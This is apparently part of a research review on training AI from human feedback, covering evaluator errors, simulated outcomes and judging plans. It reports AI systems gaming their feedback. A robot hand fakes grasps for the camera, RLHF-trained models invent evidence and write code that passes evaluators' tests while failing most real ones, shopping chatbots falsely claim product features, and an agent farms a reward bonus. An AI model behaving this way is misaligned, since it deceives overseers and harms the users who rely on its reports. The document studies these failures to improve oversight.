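In *Pong*, a simple table tennis game, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. Its rallies were extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events.

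This can happen even when every answer is correct. An untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so early clips show mostly losing. An agent that learns only to avoid losing then reaches situations that no comparison covered. The standard method keeps collecting comparisons of new situations, at a rate that halves each time total experience doubles.

Questions about plans could have covered winning from the start, since an evaluator can say she prefers winning a point to a long rally without seeing a point won. But such questions only cover situations that somebody thinks to describe, and the researchers would probably not have thought to ask about an endless rally before they saw one.

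### The hand in front of the camera

Training on *Pong* went wrong because the evaluators' answers covered too few situations. In OpenAI's example of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the answers themselves were wrong. A flat picture doesn't show depth directly, so a hand held in front of an object can look much like a hand closed around it. The evaluators' approval taught the robot to keep its hand between the object and the camera.

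More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have repeated the mistake. OpenAI says that the white lines it added as depth cues solved the problem, but somebody first had to notice that the robot was not holding anything. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the evaluators were wrong before or after the change, so the case shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

If the robot had been able to submit plans, an evaluator could easily have chosen "close the fingers around the object" over "hold the hand in front of the object", whatever the camera angle. She would still have needed a good view to check that the robot carried out the plan.

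### Do people judge only what they see?

Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip, or by regret. In their game, a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. A move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game.

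The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers excluded participants who had misunderstood the task, leaving 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The two scores can rank the same pair of clips differently. Suppose the destination is six squares ahead of the van and the two squares behind it contain coins. In one clip, the van moves back three squares, collects both coins and scores −1. In the other, it moves forward three squares and scores −3. Moving back is therefore better by 2 points on partial return. The coins stay in place, so the van can collect them again on its return, but its best possible final score is still only 43, compared with 45 after moving forward. Moving forward is therefore better by 2 points on regret.

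Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. In terms of the geometric mean, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model gave them about 54%. Neither model predicted individual answers well, but other evidence also suggests that people looked ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

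Knox and colleagues then used the answers to train agents. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. The experiment's design favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second set of pairs only to improve its results. In these pairs, one path ended the game early, so the two paths had different lengths. Without these pairs, the reward's zero point was undetermined, and agents trained with partial return did worse than agents that moved at random.

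This experiment is also relevant to plans. Each move in the game has only one possible result, so a path drawn on the map looks the same whether it is a completed trip or a plan. The answers suggest that people take future consequences into account when they know the rules, the rewards and the map. They don't show how well people can forecast when they have to guess at any of these, as they usually would with a real plan.

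### Changing how people answer

Marklund and Van Roy's method adapts to the way people judge clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get people to judge clips the way the algorithm assumes. They used the same delivery game and tested three interventions, each with one group steered towards partial return, one towards regret, and a control group.

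- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This is only a test of principle, since a real system would not know the true rewards.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised choosing by it, with feedback. The partial return group also learned not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to score more later.
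- **Rewording.** The control question, "Which path do you prefer?", became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the intended score. In each pair, the first percentage is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers steered towards that score.

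| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's preferences were already closer to regret than to partial return, which left less room to steer them towards regret. People also seemed to find regret more natural. After training in the original game, the regret group rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 in the partial return group. But calculating regret was tiring, and participants who had to apply it to a second game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return.

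Rewording the question to ask about immediate outcomes moved people about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but the van's position at the end of a path still influenced their answers. Instructions of this kind, which are similar to those Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, probably reduce forecasting without eliminating it.

These figures come from small, carefully selected groups. The researchers discarded the data of 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, because those participants had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. The statistical tests also count answers rather than people, and 500 answers from ten people are weaker evidence than one answer each from 500 people.

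Agents didn't always improve when people's answers agreed more closely with the assumed score. People trained to use partial return in the original game followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving. The researchers again attribute this to the undetermined zero point.

In a further experiment, some squares became tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map, so entering one was a good idea when the van was far from its destination but a bad one when it was close. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which resembles a question about a plan because it treats the path as a beginning. Their answers agreed with a score that combines the rewards in the clip with the value of the final position 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the control group. Agreement with regret was 61.2% when people were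 asked about decision-making, compared with 65.9% for the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In all of these clips, people could see where the tunnel had led. A lucky exit can make a bad decision look good, and asking people about the quality of the decision didn't reliably correct for this. People judging a plan to enter the tunnel wouldn't know the exit, so luck couldn't mislead them in the same way. They would have to weigh the possible exits themselves, and the experiment didn't test whether people do that well.

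### When training makes mistakes harder to see

The evaluators in the delivery game judged paths that nobody had optimised to please them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how people's accuracy changes after a system has trained on human approval or an imitation of it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for Christiano and colleagues' approach when developers apply it to language models.

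In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the researchers paid people more for correct judgements.

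The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators therefore did not provide the training rewards.

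| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

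The models' true accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the row, made more errors after training than before. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since people used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540).

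The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes people looked for first. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

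When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore probably came from flaws in the original rewards rather than from training in general. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and the study didn't test whether people with unlimited time would have avoided the errors. Participants also judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't show whether seeing a second answer beside the first would have helped.

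These people had all the information they needed, unlike the evaluators of the robot hand, but some misread it or checked too little of it. A written plan could mislead an evaluator in the same ways, through invented evidence or a consistent argument for the wrong conclusion. She would also have fewer ways to check it, because she can't run a program that the agent hasn't written yet. But the study tested only finished work, so it doesn't show how much worse people would do with plans.

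### Long recordings of agents at work

Agents can now work on a computer for hours, and their work is usually recorded as a trace, a written log of their actions, the results and often their reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked such traces. The researchers designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Evaluators' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a new display has made their judgements more accurate.

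*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises related research. In one study, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what their AI assistant had produced. In interviews, 17 developers said their oversight relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Both findings suggest that people will miss more in longer recordings, but no experiment appears to have measured how their accuracy changes with length.

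*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well AI models could judge which of two complete trajectories was better. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for language models that read both trajectories together, probably because this doubles the text they must read at once. Models that scored each trajectory separately declined more gradually.

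It is also harder to find where an agent went wrong in a longer trajectory. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy at finding the first error was about 11 to 22 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of trajectories, while their accuracy on individual steps was about 4 to 13 points lower. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing methods found the critical mistake in 35% to 50% of short trajectories and less than 15% of long ones. Its own method found the mistake in over 20% of the longest trajectories.

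These results don't carry over directly to people, who have different limits from language models. One obvious limit for people is time. At three-quarters of a word per token, two trajectories of 32,000 tokens each together contain about 48,000 words. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, whereas the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments compared two clips in a few seconds. Longer clips helped those contractors by providing context, but at this length an evaluator will probably have to skip most of the text or rely on a summary. If the agent writes the summary, she is again judging a description that training may have made more convincing than accurate.

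*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested automated judges on long computer tasks and found that they had to both pick out the relevant evidence and work out what it meant for the user's request. Extra tools improved some judges but made little difference to others. The benchmark did not measure how often independent people agreed about the same trajectories, so it provides no human standard for comparing the judges' errors.

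## Experiments in which people judge simulated outcomes

A learned world model can simulate a car leaving the road, so an evaluator can judge that outcome without a car actually leaving the road, whereas a recording would require one to do so first. But if the model's prediction is wrong, the evaluator's feedback can mislead the agent even if she correctly judged what she saw.

### Asking about invented behaviour

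*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, an early system that generates hypothetical behaviour and asks people about it. ReQueST first learns a world model from existing data, such as recordings of random driving. One part of the model generates starting situations, and another predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they assign a probability $p_\phi(\tau)$ to any trajectory $\tau$. When the states are images, a neural network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and the system searches over these numbers instead of pixels.

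The system then looks for the trajectory that is most worth showing to the evaluator:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

$J$ measures how useful the evaluator's answer would be, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to look. In each round, the system runs this search with four different versions of $J$:

| Behaviour the search looks for | Reason for asking about it |
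|---|---|
| The reward models disagree about it most | The answer will probably change their predictions |
| It has the highest predicted reward | It may be bad behaviour that the reward models overrate |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Dangerous behaviour is rare in ordinary data |
| It differs most from earlier questions | Early in training, the reward models can't yet tell what they don't know |

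The evaluator labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict her labels, and the system averages their probabilities. The reward for a step is

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c}p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c,$$

where $R_c$ is a fixed number for each label $c$. In their driving task, Reddy and colleagues set it to 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe. If the networks give a step a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 5.9. With the values from their navigation task, which were 1, 0 and −10, the same step would get −0.4. The evaluator therefore decides what is unsafe, but the designer decides how much that matters.

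The rounds continue until the evaluator is satisfied with the reward model. She can partly judge this from the clips she is asked about, because those with the highest predicted reward show which behaviour the model currently rates as good. A planner then controls the agent using model predictive control. It simulates different sequences of actions in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, starts on the best sequence and soon plans again.

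Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that answered from the true reward function. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Agents trained on recordings got no information about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. With ReQueST, the simulated user labelled the trap without the agent having to visit it, and the agent never fell in. ReQueST's reward model also wrongly predicted high rewards beyond the goal at first. The search for high predicted rewards exposed this error by leading to that area, which the simulated user labelled neutral.

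This task shows how well asking about invented behaviour can work when the world model is correct. The researchers wrote the model by hand, and each question showed a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. They also designed the task so that recordings would rarely show the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than learning from recordings. The same was true of a second task, recognising handwritten digits.

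The driving task, a video game called Car Racing, was a harder test because the system had to learn its world model from images. ReQueST did better than learning from recordings, even though training and test conditions were the same. This was mostly because the recordings lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Clips with the lowest predicted reward helped most. But the first version of the search produced clips that nobody could understand, even with a high $\lambda$, so Reddy and colleagues had to start every clip from a real frame and tie the later frames more closely to the world model's predictions.

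### People watching an imperfect simulation

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors first spent 8 hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to visit as much of it as possible, including the edges, without falling off. Their recordings trained the world model. One contractor at a time then judged simulated clips of 50 frames. The contractor used the mouse to draw a curve under each clip, rather than comparing clips, to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, from −1 to 1. Drawing the 700 curves took 10 hours, compared with 160 hours for the exploration.

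The resulting agent ate two apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs. An agent that learned from the true reward by trial and error ate all three apples, but fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. Removing those mistakes from the data made little difference to the agent's safety.

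In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks encoded the reward, as in the tampering experiments of Uesato and colleagues. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart and ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, presumably because their reward came from the contractors' curves and moving the blocks did not change it.

The simulation had obvious faults. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the world model placed them at random. Rahtz and colleagues report that these faults made both the agent's behaviour and the human feedback worse. The contractors' instructions had to cover apples that vanished before the agent reached them and apples that came back.

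Raters were instructed to draw the curve at 0 when a scene was too blurry to make out. Unlike a "can't tell" answer that is discarded, a zero trains the reward model to treat blur as neutral. The edge of the arena scored −1, so a planner could in principle choose a future that became blurry over one that clearly showed the edge. Rahtz and colleagues don't report that this happened.

A good enough world model would also let people check an agent before using it, by watching it act in the simulation, but this one didn't stay accurate for long enough. The researchers instead chose their reward models' settings by testing agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application.

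### Comparing simulated clips

The most direct counterpart to the experiments of Christiano and colleagues is in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), where people compared pairs of simulated clips from the Car Racing game. The comparisons came from people because the game's true reward function can't score frames generated by a world model.

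They also changed how the system finds behaviour to ask about. On their computers, ReQueST took over 3 minutes to produce one 50-step clip, so the user would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best-performing agent. Instead, a person drove in the simulation for 5 minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times, and the system cut clips from these drives at random. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's and led to somewhat better driving, although with ten test drives per method the difference could have been due to chance ($p=0.06$).

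A comparison took about 7 seconds, while a single label of good, unsafe or neutral took less than 2. But after 20 minutes of a person's time, the agents trained on comparisons drove considerably better than those trained on labels. Comparisons therefore seem to work better than labels for simulated trajectories, as they do in ordinary simulators, though the evidence comes mainly from one person's answers in one game.

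In one version of the method, the evaluator also gave a reason for each preference. If one clip was unsafe, the other was preferred with a target probability of 1. If both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ between the clips gives a probability of exactly 0.75, while a target of 1 always favors a larger difference. The agent slowed down in bends and spent less time on the grass, but covered less of the track. It still performed well when the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they scrambled answers about unsafe clips, it failed once the error rate passed 15%. A world model that often drew the edge of the road in the wrong place could presumably cause similar failures.

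Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the procedure with worse world models to see how much the quality of the simulation mattered. The original model was trained on 600 recordings. A model trained on 25 could barely depict a bend, but the agent still drove fairly well, especially when the evaluator had given reasons. With a model trained on 10, the car could hardly drive because the planner could no longer predict the effects of its actions.

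The evaluator could apparently convey that the car should stay on the road even when the road looked wrong. This may depend on the goal being simple to recognise. If the goal had depended on details that a poor simulation leaves out, the evaluator could not have conveyed it through comparisons. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the agent perform much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with driving and green with danger.

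### Feedback before and after the outcome

In all of these experiments, the evaluator saw only the simulation. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of showing a simulated outcome by collecting feedback on a chatbot's advice both with and without one. Feedback given straight after a conversation follows the foresight value, which is the value the customer expects given her beliefs. Feedback given after the simulated outcome is meant to follow the hindsight value, which uses the world model's predictions in place of her beliefs. The conversation can affect the hindsight value only through what she decides to do.

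The chatbots advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each of the three tasks had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops, and each conversation was about three options from one category. Each option had a price and eight features, and its description could say that a feature was present or absent, or leave this unspecified. Only the chatbot could see the full descriptions, so the customer had to ask about the options. Each customer had one firm requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

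True utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that did not meet her requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution:

| Option | Price | Resolution | True utility of buying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
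| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that B had 8K resolution, and she bought it. One trained on simulated outcomes recommended C.

All the feedback used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, not from people. The model also simulated the customer and served as the world model. For each task, it generated 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop had given better service. In the hindsight condition, the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before choosing between the shops.

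Liang and colleagues used these comparisons to train smaller language models with PPO and DPO. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the chatbot to score well with a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. The results below are for shopping, with Llama-2-7b as the chatbot. Satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
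|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, since only those purchases count as negative. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility both rose. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

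The training also had effects outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, Llama-3-8b's average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, the corresponding scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58. Training on simulated outcomes therefore improved the TrustLLM score, while on HaluEval it mainly avoided the drop seen with immediate feedback.

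### Trying the chatbots on people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on simulated outcomes. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the item.

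| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row may be the most worrying result for anyone who relies on immediate feedback. People rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and the true utility of their purchases.

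These participants tested the chatbots but did not train them, so the study does not show what the chatbots would have learned from human feedback. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and in all ten cases the majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B. This agreement is reassuring, but ten pairs are too few to measure it precisely. A model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it on all ten.

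Advice to a shopper is also only partly like a plan. People judge both before seeing the consequences, and both can score well by raising expectations. But the shopper carries out the advice herself, so there is no plan-execution gap. Her mistakes were about existing facts, such as a television's resolution, which she could have checked by looking at the product. A plan with many steps and uncertain results is harder to forecast, both for a person and for a world model.

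### Outcomes the customer never sees

In the main experiments, the simulated customer learned only about the product she had bought, so a chatbot could still mislead her about the others. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, and cost $950 and $770. Option C cost $584, and its description didn't mention them. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that C had adjustable racks, while one trained on simulated outcomes told her that A was the only suitable option.

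She bought A, and the racks were adjustable. Her true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, much better than the −1 she would have got from C. But she couldn't learn from the outcome that she had overpaid by $180. Simulating the outcome corrected her forecast about the product she bought, but she still had an observation error about the other products. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers full information about every option, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

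How far into the future a simulation runs matters for the same reason. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what the evaluator misses if it stops after $N$ steps. With discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, the missing part changes the difference between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10. The bound assumes that the part she sees is accurate, but longer simulations are more likely to contain errors. If a world model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, only 61% of its 50-step simulations will be free of errors, compared with 90% of its 10-step ones.

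### When the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead anyone. If the world model does not take the conversation as input, the chatbot's words can change what a customer believes about a television but not what the world model predicts about it. Exaggerating television B's picture quality will therefore not improve the simulated picture.

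This is right but incomplete. Suppose the world model wrongly represents B as an 8K television. Buying B would then seem ideal, because it meets the requirement at the lowest price. Its apparent utility would be 1, while that of C would fall to 1,010/1,438, or 0.70. Training would reward the chatbot for getting customers to buy B, and the easiest way to do that is to tell them that it has 8K resolution, the same false claim that immediate feedback rewarded. The chatbot can't change the world model's mistake, but by influencing what the customer buys, it can influence whether the mistake affects the simulated outcome.

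The separation is also incomplete in practice. The evaluator sees both the conversation and the outcome before giving feedback, so a pleasant conversation can still raise the score. In the main experiments, a customer who bought nothing got no new information from the outcome, so her feedback could depend only on the conversation.

A world model's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern that training can exploit. If the world model classified a random 10% of unsuitable products as suitable, unsuitable products would look a little better than they are, but honest advice would still score higher on average. If it instead made this error whenever a product's description left a feature unspecified, the chatbot could learn to recommend those products.

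Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B world model with a weaker one, Llama-2-7b, the same model the chatbot used. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 and satisfaction rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The chatbot was still far better than one trained on immediate feedback. The gap between satisfaction and utility grew from 0.23 to 0.37, as one would expect if training had begun to exploit the world model's errors, though a difference of this size is weak evidence. The task also demanded little of the world model, which only had to identify whether a product had a certain feature.

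Planning with the world model is riskier, because the agent searches the model's predictions directly. Rahtz and colleagues' planner imagined 128 futures at a time and chose the one with the highest predicted reward. If 1% of imagined futures contained an apple that didn't exist, a set of 128 would include at least one such future 72% of the time. The same selection effect therefore applies to the world model's errors as well as the evaluator's. Replanning limits the damage, since the agent carried out only the first 50 of 100 planned steps before looking at the real arena again.

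The clearest exploit that Rahtz and colleagues found was in the reward, so a more accurate world model would not have prevented it. They had added a bonus for eating an apple, which the software gave whenever a high predicted reward suddenly dropped. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back.

World models have improved greatly since then. Kazantzidis and colleagues point to V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video but still needed further training on robot data. Better models make fewer errors, but an agent that searches more extensively can still find those that remain.

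People could also help correct a world model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons to repair the model, especially where an agent could exploit it, and 1,600 answers were enough to reduce the prediction errors of existing models. In a separate test with simple games, the answers came from a program that knew the true result of each action and chose the closer of two predictions. A new world model learned a recognisable but incorrect version of the game from 1,000 answers, and learned to match the real game from a million.

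A person's answers to such questions would reflect her beliefs about the world, including any mistaken ones. The commuter who thinks route B is slow one day in ten, when the true odds are three in ten, would choose a simulator with her odds over one with the true odds. An agent that planned with the simulator she chose would then take route B.

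## Experiments in which proposals are judged before they are carried out

An evaluator who judges a written plan cannot see its outcome, even in simulation. Researchers can test how accurate these judgements are by recording them, having someone carry out the plans, and comparing the judgements with the results. This is expensive when the plans need expert judges. The most careful studies concern research ideas.

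### The same ideas before and after

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that other experts had already rated. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, that is, of wording requests to get better answers. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24.

Each participant named some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told who or what had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares the average scores in these reviews, from 1 to 10, with the scores the ideas had received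 before they were carried out.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas went from significantly ahead on every measure to behind on every measure, but the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. If each review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that experts overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

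The selection effect described earlier does not explain the drop, because the researchers assigned the ideas at random instead of choosing the ones with the highest scores.

The average scores of the human ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score, but this doesn't mean that reviewers had predicted which of them would work. The correlation between an idea's expected and later effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. If scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation $r$, the chance that two ideas keep the same order is

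$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which gives 51% for human ideas and 56% for AI ideas. Someone who used the first scores to pick the more effective of two ideas would have agreed with the later scores only slightly more often than a coin. The true figures may be better than this. Each average comes from a handful of reviewers who disagree with each other, and with so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5. Even then, only two pairs in three would keep their order.

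### Why the scores fell

Part of the drop came from changes participants made when they carried out the ideas. They made about three per idea, all to the details of the experiments. A reviewer had been impressed that one AI idea called for native speakers to rate a model's answers. The participant used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Participants made this kind of substitution in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

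They think a more important reason is that reviewers considered different things before and after the ideas were carried out. Once reviewers had a paper to read, they looked at the results and noticed missing comparisons with other methods, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measures. Before that, they often assumed the idea would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper."

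This reviewer scored how good the paper would be if the method worked, so the score wasn't exactly a forecast error. In the same review, the reviewer described the outcome as hard to predict and noted that the method might fail. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour ideas that would be exciting if they succeeded, however unlikely success was. Asking reviewers separately for the chance of success might help, provided that they can estimate it.

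The later scores are also opinions, and they came from different reviewers. Participants spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), which could have hurt the results. But reviewers rated the execution of both groups of ideas almost equally, both for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons directly and checked the answers against experimental results instead of reviewers' opinions. They collected pairs of methods that had been tested against each other in the same published paper, described each method without its results, and asked which one had won on more benchmarks (standard tests).

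Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 of these pairs. Five experts answered each question, and each took about 9 minutes. The majority was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9%. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but that figure is generous because the researchers chose those experts based on their answers to the same questions.

With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging part of their collection. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts apparently shared few insights, and those they did share didn't lead them to the right answers. Mathematically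 complex ideas that didn't work often misled them.

Language models were no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right on about half of 1,585 pairs. After further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 earlier pairs whose winners were known, and with a tool that searched for related papers, it was right on 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs, it was right on 64.4%, only seven pairs more than the experts' majority. But the model's test was stricter, because an answer counted only if the model gave the same one with the two ideas in reverse order.

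The improvement came from training on results rather than on people's opinions about the ideas. A reward model can therefore judge plans without copying human forecasts, if enough similar plans have already been carried out. It is less clear how well this works for new kinds of plan. Wen and colleagues also had their system predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas would beat the existing method it was meant to improve on. It was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

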